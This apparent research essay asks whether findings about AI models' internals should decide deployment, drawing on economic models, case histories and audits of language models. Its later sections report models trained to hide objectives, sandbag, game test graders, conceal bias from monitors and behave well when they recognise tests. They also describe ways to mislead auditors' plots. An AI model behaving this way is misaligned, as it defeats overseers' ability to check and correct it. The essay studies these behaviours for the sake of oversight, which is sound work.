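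A seller may also be able to choose a convenient test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who don't yet know the quality of what they are selling and can decide which kind of test to pay for. Simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market. A buyer who sees only a pass can't tell whether a system barely met the standard or easily exceeded it. In the model, a public planner could improve matters by raising the standard, which is a reason not to let developers set it themselves.

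### Governments that see AI as the industry does

A government might make all these problems worse if it came to share the industry's view of regulation. Regulatory capture happens when a powerful industry steers the bodies that oversee it towards its own benefit. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, June 2026) lists 27 ways this happens, including lobbying, hiding or minimising harms, and governments repeating the industry's positions while giving little weight to anyone else's. An official who had adopted the industry's outlook could dismiss an adverse finding without a bribe or an order, because she would sincerely regard it as red tape.

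Birhane and colleagues examined 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. These figures do not measure how common capture is, and the researchers say they did not set out to measure it. A quarter of the articles came from a collection they had built around the subject. Classifying the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people working separately chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

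The study concerns influence over laws and public debate, and it contains no case in which an official suppressed an interpretability result. It quotes the European Union's AI Act, whose stated purpose is to "promote the uptake" of trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection, and says that these aims reflect what the public wants. It objects to companies having too much influence over how governments pursue those aims, not to adoption itself.

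### Whether the adoption rationale is to blame

Defenders of the adoption rationale can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the rationale is the cause. The deployer that bears a fifth of the harm has no pro-adoption mandate. If a government funded the same inspection to protect patients, the deployer would make the same calculation and release the same flagged systems. If it bore all the harm, it would pay up to 2.75 per system for the inspection, even if the government had funded the research only to increase adoption. On this account, the problem is who bears the harm and who decides, and changing the reason for funding the research would affect neither. The remedies are to make deployers pay for more of the harm and to give the decision to someone with no stake in the release. Shavell's 1983 paper recommends using liability and safety regulation together because each has weaknesses.

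This reply is convincing about companies but less so about officials whose superiors count deployments. Suppose an official considers all of a system's benefits but only half of its harm. Releasing the 175 flagged systems would be worth 850 − 1,800 = −950 to her, so she would hold them back. If she also earned credit worth 6 for every system in use, the credit would add 1,050, bringing the total to 100, and she would release them. To act on a flag, she would then have to consider about 53 per cent of the harm, up from 24 per cent without the credit.

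A mandate to promote adoption can thus reverse a decision that a sentence in a research plan would not affect. The risk is greatest where one body both promotes AI and judges it, as CAISI might have to do inside the Commerce Department. AI Forge is a less clear case. Funding research is not the same as approving systems, but AI Forge's sponsors include likely customers and influence which questions researchers ask.

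The official's decision also depends on what earns the credit. If she received it only for systems that proved sound, releasing the flagged ones would be worth 1,360 − 1,800 = −440 to her, and she would hold them back. She would then act on a flag if she gave weight to more than about 38 per cent of the harm. A ministry could approximate this rule by counting only systems that still worked well after a year, but a flaw like the classifier's reliance on chalk marks might take longer to show.

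## The view that interpretability should not decide deployment

Some researchers doubt that a finding about a system's internals can be a good reason to stop it, which supporters and critics of the adoption rationale both assume. These researchers would judge a system mainly by testing what it does in the job its buyers want it for. On their view, an official who approves a system despite an engineer's worries about its internal activity may be relying on better evidence.

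### The case for judging behaviour

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants to know whether it will diagnose the hospital's own patients correctly. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, turns this into a definition. The buyer writes a "trust contract", which sets out the tasks, the kind of data and what counts as success. The model's trustworthiness is then

P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour).

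Interpretability can supply some of the evidence, but it matters only if it helps to predict what the model will do.

Shen ranks access to a model by level. At level 0, people don't know the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like but can't see inside it, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. Someone at level 2 can try any task on any data and so can gather evidence about any contract. Shen concludes that level 2 is enough for judging a model and that interpretability is unnecessary. Insight into a complex system is also not sufficient without running it, since programmers test code they have already read.

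The proof is short because it allows unlimited testing. Shen concedes that testing could take enormous effort in practice and that a buyer may have no data from the setting where it will use the model. For example, a factory can't photograph welds from a production line it hasn't built yet.

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, argues in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that "judicious testing should be enough" for AI models, as it is for drugs. Doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs. Nobody fully knows how most of them work, but doctors use them because randomised trials showed that they help. Shah makes an exception for software that automatically denies people things like job interviews, bail or loans. In those cases, he wants the law to require a causal explanation.

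One of Shah's examples is a model that predicted deaths in hospital using signs such as a visit from a priest. This cue isn't a flaw if staff use the model only to decide when to call the family, because they just need to know that nine of its last ten predictions were right. Doctors who learned about the cue might still stop trusting the model, since priests don't cause deaths. The cue would be a serious flaw in a model that chose patients for intensive care, because the priest usually comes after the doctors have lost hope. An engineer who found the cue inside the model couldn't tell whether it was a flaw without knowing how the hospital would use the prediction.

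Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose a replacement for interpretability as the test for deployment. They point out that nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's brain to license her. The authorities rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of her results, liability and the power to withdraw her licence. Konrad and colleagues would authorise an AI system only for a particular use, and only if the deployer had six things in place:

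- a defined domain of use
- a way to check the outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is accountable
- a route of appeal for the people affected
- a procedure for withdrawing the system

Each item scores 0 or 1, and the lowest score determines the outcome, so excellent test results can't make up for a missing appeal process. Approval covers a particular use of a model rather than the model itself, because performance varies between similar tasks. In one cited field experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a harder one correctly.

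Regulators have yet to build much of this. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 62 had documents that included a prospective study to monitor the device after release. So Shah's comparison with drugs is partly an argument for testing that many AI products haven't had.

None of the six items concerns a model's internals, although Konrad and colleagues accept findings about them as one kind of evidence. They argue that such evidence shouldn't decide deployment, citing a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that reported a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internal activity and the model's output behaviour. Konrad and colleagues conclude that understanding a model doesn't give people control over it. This is a good argument against relying on interpretability to repair a model, but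 a hospital can reject a model without being able to correct it.

### Doubts about the methods

Other critics think the methods don't produce much understanding. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, criticise attempts to explain a model's behaviour by identifying the neurons and circuits responsible. They compare this to forecasting the weather by tracking every molecule in the air. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph of explanation, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model to do the same thing. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

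Hendrycks and Hiscott also find the field's record poor. In 2020, researchers replaced some of an image network's layers with random values and found that the heat maps meant to explain its decisions barely changed, so the maps couldn't have been showing what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found a neuron that seemed to respond to one theme but responded to something else on a different collection of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled a single task, and the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's activity into features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

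Hendrycks and Hiscott do favour some study of internals. They support work on patterns spread across many neurons, which researchers can detect and adjust much as they do with probes and steering. Their point about compression applies mainly to complete explanations, and an adverse finding can be very short. For example, the finding that the weld classifier looks for chalk leaves out nearly everything else about the classifier, but it is still a good reason not to use the classifier on a new production line.

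Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. The tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of a model's computation to check their explanations against. Networks seem to contain a long tail of odd special-case rules, and a sufficiently capable model might learn to hide its reasoning from the tools. Above all, like Orgad and colleagues, he sees no good way to verify that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because even if researchers understood 99 per cent of a model, the mechanism might be in the rest.

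Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests would be highly reliable either, at least for AI far more capable than people. He recommends combining imperfect methods, including probes that take little compute. By December 2025, his team had stopped trying to understand models completely and was choosing work it could check against concrete safety problems, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

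### Clean results and flags

Replying to readers, Nanda clarified that his claim was about showing that a model is not deceptive. He is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Shen also thinks interpretability is especially useful for finding a model's limits, and gives the example of an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it. Medicine has a similar asymmetry. A company can win approval for a drug without knowing how it works, but laboratory evidence that the drug damages heart cells may end its development before any patient takes it.

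The earlier inspection, with its 60 per cent detection rate and 10 per cent rate of false alarms, shows how this can happen with a weak method. Among the 1,000 systems in that example, it changes the chance of a flaw from 15 per cent to

60 ÷ (60 + 765) ≈ 7% for a system that passes, and

90 ÷ (90 + 85) ≈ 51% for a system that the inspection flags.

At the earlier payoffs, deployment is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is below 20 per cent. At 15 per cent, a buyer would deploy without an inspection, so a clean result changes nothing, but a flag reverses the decision. A more cautious hospital might accept no more than a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, and a clean result could satisfy it only if the inspection caught about 95 per cent of flawed systems. An inspection that caught just 30 per cent would be too weak to clear a system for that hospital, but a flag from it would still be enough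 to stop the first buyer from deploying, since it would raise the chance of a flaw to about 35 per cent, above the 20 per cent limit.

All this depends on the false alarm rate, which is how often the inspection flags systems that are sound. The table varies only that rate and keeps the detection rate at 60 per cent.

| Sound systems wrongly flagged | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after a flag |
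|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 91% |
| 10% | 7% | 51% |
| 30% | 9% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% | 15% |

False alarms have little effect on how strongly a clean result indicates a sound system unless they are very common, but they largely determine how strongly a flag indicates a flaw. In the last row, the inspection flags sound and flawed systems equally often, so its results give no information about whether a system is flawed.

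The effect of a test result also depends on how common flaws are. In the earlier case, where 25 per cent of systems were flawed, a clean result changed a careful buyer's mind because it lowered the chance of a flaw to about 13 per cent. If only 1 per cent were flawed, a flag would raise the chance to just 6 per cent. That would justify holding back a system if the harm from failure were 500, but not if it were 40. When flaws are rare, the case for acting on a flag therefore depends on failure being very harmful.

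### Why the rate of false alarms is seldom known

To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough such cases for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome.

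A language model's misleading answer may be a trained reflex. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what the owner believes. Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a fictional role, such as a secret agent guarding a facility, and it is unclear whether a model that plays along intends to deceive anyone. A prompt can also seem to change what the model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. If researchers label such cases wrongly, their figures for missed deception and false alarms will both be wrong. Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem, including taking labels from the model's chain of thought, and judge them helpful but insufficient on their own.

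Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Researchers deliberately trained it on biased data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. Smith and colleagues can't say whether a deception detector should flag this, because the model might be concealing its bias deliberately or just following a habit. A bank would not need to settle this, since the summaries discriminate either way. The question matters more when a developer wants to predict what a model will do in untested situations.

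A probe's error rate, even if well measured, may not be the figure that a deployment decision needs. Researchers usually test probes on single responses, whereas a regulator has to judge a whole system. A probe that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest responses would flag about ten in 1,000 responses from an honest model. If one flagged response were enough to fail the system, nearly every honest model would fail.

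The problem is easier when the finding concerns a shortcut. An engineer who suspects that the weld classifier relies on chalk can draw a chalk mark on a photograph of a sound weld and see whether the classification changes. This test would reveal a false alarm within minutes.

### Weighing a flag against good test results

Supporters of behavioural testing can point out that an internal signal is easy to misread. A concealment feature might be active because a model is hiding evidence of a failed test, or because it is helping someone plan a surprise party. If the system has behaved well in thousands of realistic trials, they would trust those results over the signal.

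The best reply is that a model, unlike a drug, may recognise a trial and behave well because of it, as some language models have done. A reader of Nanda's post made the more general point that tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one if both give the same answers in every test. Only tests that covered every possible input would avoid this problem. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, and they call such evidence necessary wherever no other signal is reliable. That is a large concession for the most capable models, but it doesn't make interpretability a condition for every deployment.

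How much a flag should count therefore depends on how reliable the behavioural tests are. Suppose the tests catch 90 per cent of flawed systems and wrongly fail 2 per cent of sound ones. A system that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being flawed. If the inspection then flags it, and the two methods make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to about 10 per cent, and deployment is still worthwhile at the earlier payoffs. Now suppose half of the flawed systems that the tests would have caught recognise that they are being tested and behave well. A system that passes then has a 9 per cent chance of being flawed, and a flag raises this to about 37 per cent, which is ample reason to hold the system back. The testers might not know which of these cases applies.

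A flag may be sound evidence and still fail to persuade anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a probe firing, or an interpretability tool decoding sinister reasoning, is unlikely to persuade people to take a costly step such as withdrawing a model. They will want to see the model do something bad that they can understand. A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay adds that evidence too technical to convince most people can still help those trying to form correct beliefs. An official with expert advisers might be one of them.

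Redwood Research still sees uses for internal evidence. Testers could use it to find an input on which the model misbehaves, provided they don't search so hard that any model would look bad. It could also trigger a commitment the developer had made in advance, perhaps in a binding contract. For example, the developer might agree to delay a release if a particular probe fired above a set level on a fixed group of tasks. The developer would have to choose the level before knowing the result, and would need an estimate of how often a sound model would exceed it.

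## Predictive systems that were stopped, or kept, after someone saw how they worked

Hospitals, companies and governments were deciding what to do about flawed models long before anyone built a probe for concealment. The best-documented cases involve predictive systems, which assign a score or category to a person or an image. In some cases, people based their decision on how the system worked. In others, they stopped a system because of its results, or kept it despite knowing something was wrong.

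### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then save money by admitting the patients at high risk and treating the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes this research. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

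The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. According to a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the system learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consulted by the team thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered asthmatic patients' risk.

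The team inferred that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, though nobody had seen the rule inside one. It knew several ways to correct the pattern, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but it had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore judged the neural networks too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

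The team therefore decided against the neural networks because of a finding about the internals of a different model. The networks would have scored better on an ordinary outcome test. Patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model gained accuracy by treating asthma as protective. A clinical trial might have exposed the flaw by harming patients, but the team never ran one with the networks. Nobody knows how many people the networks would have harmed, or whether their greater accuracy would have saved more.

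Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a newer kind of readable model on it. The model adds up one curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here *y* records whether the patient died, each *x* is an input such as age, and *g* converts a probability into a score that can be calculated by addition. A doctor can look at the curve for any input and redraw it if it is wrong. On these patients, the model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read.

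The new model learned the asthma pattern too. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, probably for the same reason. The researchers in the 1990s had missed both patterns even though they had readable models, so a readable model evidently helps only with the flaws that its readers recognise.

The asthma pattern is a flaw only for some uses, as with the model that used a priest's visit to predict death. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, because an insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, and asthmatics do well under it.

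### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, Amazon began building programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on five anonymous sources who knew the project. A team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. The CVs covered ten years, and most came from men.

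By 2015, Amazon had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". It favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed". Dastin doesn't explain how the team discovered this. Since the findings concern single words, somebody had presumably either read the models' weights or changed words in a CV and seen how the rating changed.

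Amazon edited the programs to ignore those terms. Dastin's sources said the models could still have found other ways to discriminate. Executives lost hope, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Amazon seems to have continued the work for a year or more after discovering the bias, though writers on AI often cite the case as one in which a company saw bias and stopped. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said that its results were almost random when Amazon closed the project. These poor results may have mattered as much as the words that the team found, and the sources do not separate the two reasons. It is also unclear how much harm the tool did. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. One source told Dastin that Amazon kept a much weaker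 version to remove duplicate profiles, and another said that a new team was trying again.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the start. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation, a job caseworkers had been doing by hand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated jointly. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a descendant of Caruana's pneumonia model that also reads a score for each input from a curve and adds up the scores. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who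 could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

The city also gave the journalists several versions of the model, so outsiders could see how it treated each input. But an outcome test revealed the bias. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators then checked the people it had flagged, without consequences for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

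| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

City officials judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged, because they wanted needless investigations to fall equally on every group. The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by that standard. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so the model was unfair to the Dutch by another reasonable standard. If groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no adjustment can make all these measures equal across groups at once.

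A reader could have approved all 15 curves and still missed the problem. Suppose people with many past addresses do make more errors in their applications, so the curve for addresses looks sensible. If honest migrants also move house more often than honest Dutch citizens, the model will still wrongly flag more of the migrants, and the curve doesn't show how often each group moves.

The City of Amsterdam retrained the model with different weights on its training examples, and the gap between nationalities nearly vanished. The city then claimed in a public register of algorithms that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process did and judged applications better than its staff did.

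The model went live in a pilot in the summer of 2023 and scored nearly 1,600 applications. It increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, making it 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold. The training data seem to explain the excess, because more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The reversed bias was harder to explain.

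Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, although members of the project team wanted about another year to refine the model. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. By the city's rough estimate, it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultants Deloitte. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to drop the project in March 2022, before any of these tests, because it thought the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The city went ahead despite that objection and stopped because of the pilot's results.

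In the invented example of 1,000 systems, a system that nobody deploys is worth zero. Amsterdam's alternative to Smart Check was to return to its caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back to the old process was "a bit like no decision".

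### Systems that stayed in use

Dutch probation officers use a formula called OxRec to estimate the risk that a suspect or offender will commit another crime. They apply it about 44,000 times a year when advising prosecutors and judges. The formula is public and fairly simple. In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate examined the probation service's software and found that the software had miscalculated the risk ever since its introduction in 2018.

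*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, describes three defects in the OxRec software. Using simulations, the inspectorate estimated that correct software would have put about 21 per cent of people in a different risk category, usually a higher one. Its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), explains that the software mixed up the formulas for prisoners and suspects. The software also tended to underestimate the risk from drug users and from people with serious mental illnesses. Officers had little reason to notice, because an internal podcast had told them that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

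The organisations that run the probation service ignored one warning about OxRec and responded slowly to another. In 2020 Professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling, and the lower house of parliament raised the concern with the minister (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The probation service decided that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure or reduce it. The formula continued to use income and a neighbourhood score, both of which can be proxies for a migrant background.

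In July 2025, the inspectorate told the organisations' boards about its first findings, including the risks of using OxRec. The organisations began to correct the software but did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in those seven months. The state secretary for justice defended the delay in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), saying that a pause affected the daily work of many officers and that they first needed new working arrangements to maintain the quality of their advice.

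Nobody disputed the internal finding that OxRec's software was wrong, but it stayed in use because people had built their work around it. This suggests that a finding is much easier to act on before a system is deployed than seven years later. No outcome test can now measure the damage because, according to the state secretary, it is impossible to reconstruct whether officers would have given different advice.

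Epic Systems sells US hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it has stayed in use despite a less certain finding. More than half of US hospitals use it, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* explains that the model is a form of logistic regression. That makes it simple in form, but it is proprietary, and outside researchers have complained that it is opaque.

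In developing the model, Epic dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A researcher quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* objected that the model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens says her team suspects that some of the model's data encode doctors' own suspicions. If the model does rely on signs of suspicion such as a doctor's orders, its early warnings are not worth much, because they depend on the doctor having already noticed the problem.

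Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use. It credited the model with reducing the odds of death from sepsis by 44 per cent and getting antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner. Epic and its critics could both be right, because an alert might prompt staff to act faster on a suspicion they already have. Epic revised the model to rely less on antibiotic orders, according to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The argument has been mostly about outcomes, and the account of what the model relies on is still unconfirmed.

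Published cases probably overrepresent systems that somebody stopped, because a company that finds a flaw and keeps selling the product has no reason to announce it. The faults in OxRec became public because an inspectorate looked for them. Researchers who obtained internal documents learned that the Dutch agency for housing asylum seekers had piloted GeoMatch, an algorithm for placing refugees around the country, despite a report that warned of a high risk of discrimination, as Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* describes. In Sweden, the social insurance agency dropped a model for detecting benefit fraud only after journalists and the data protection authority had investigated it, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

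Other flaws stay unknown because nobody checks for them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias. The known cases therefore show that an internal finding can stop a system, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

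### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

Research on medical images is more systematic, because researchers can train networks themselves and look for shortcuts. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US sources, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Their network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. They also showed that a network could identify which of the two training sources an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images, so a network could improve its score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

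In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. Developers had often used one collection for X-rays of infected patients and another for X-rays of other people, so a network could tell the two groups apart by any difference between the collections. The networks did well on images from the collections they had trained on but much worse on images from new hospitals. Heat maps and other explanation methods suggested that they relied partly on text markers near the edges of the images and on how patients were positioned.

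In both studies, testing the networks at another hospital showed that they had a problem, and examining how they worked helped explain it. These networks are old, but the weakness persists. Michigan researchers later studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022 to explain why Epic's model performs better at some hospitals than at others.

A developer with images from only one hospital can't run that kind of test and might hope that explanations would reveal the shortcut instead. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 by training image networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They then tried heat maps, methods that measure a network's reliance on named concepts, and methods that pick out influential training examples. The explanations helped little unless someone already knew which cue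 to look for. They did especially badly with the blur, which has no specific location for a heat map to highlight. Some heat maps also highlighted a cue that the network was not using, which would have led a developer who believed them to reject a sound network.

In the same year, a Harvard-led team tested seven widely used heat-map methods against radiologists on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays. The maps were consistently worse at locating the signs of disease, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Some clinics were already using such maps for quality assurance, but Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped lead the study, warned that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

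A heat map that misses a tumour is hard to interpret, however. The map may be wrong about a network that did use the tumour, or it may correctly show that the network used something else. Only the second case counts against the network, and comparing the map with a radiologist's drawing cannot by itself distinguish the two. An engineer could learn more by covering the tumour and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

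More recent work shows that a seller could deliberately mislead an inspector. Xi Xin, Fei Huang and Giles Hooker studied partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Beyond black box AI*, they could make a discriminatory model look neutral in these plots while preserving almost all of its original predictions. The trick exploits unrealistic cases that the plots include. The curve for age, for example, may be partly based on predictions for an 18-year-old with 40 years of driving experience. A seller can flatten the curve by changing the predictions for drivers who don't exist, while real customers still pay discriminatory prices.

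Xin, Huang and Hooker tried this on data about car insurance claims and criminal offenders. They advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model is fair, especially when the company supplying the plot and the regulator reading it have opposing interests. They would instead use an inherently interpretable model where one performs as well. Such a model would make this trick harder, but Smart Check was inherently interpretable too, and finding its bias still took tests on real applicants.

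## What looking inside language models found, and what developers did about it

Amsterdam's welfare model has 15 inputs, and anyone can read how it scores each one. A large language model has billions of weights and no such list of inputs, so an inspector has to decide where to look. Researchers have planted flaws in models and had people or software look for them, to test whether access to a model's internals helps. Developers have also begun to publish what they find inside models before releasing them, so outsiders can compare the findings with the developers' decisions.

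### Searching for a planted flaw

In the experiment that Amodei described in his 2025 essay, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the training tried to identify the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The result supports giving auditors wide access, but it doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the three teams could also search the training data for clues.

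In another game that year, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such games are slow to run, and nobody can play the same one twice because they would already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with a language model, which can start fresh each time.

To give it models to investigate, they trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, some only by having them imitate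 evasive answers and others by also penalising confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could chat with the suspect model, and in most trials it also had an extra tool. At the end of each trial it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the trial counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran 16 trials for each suspect model with each set. The table gives the overall success rates for six of the sets.

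| Tool added to ordinary chat | Trials in which the investigator found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer begun for the model, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of behavioural tests | 30.9% |
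| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods make the suspect model write something other than an ordinary reply, which may be why training it not to confess worked less well against them. None of them uses the model's internals, but they require more control over the input than a chat window allows.

The five white-box tools did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, while continuing raw text raised it to 86.6 per cent. On models with the stricter training, the average success rate with white-box tools was between 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points lower than with chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

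Extra information can mislead an investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort looking into these. At other times it had good evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

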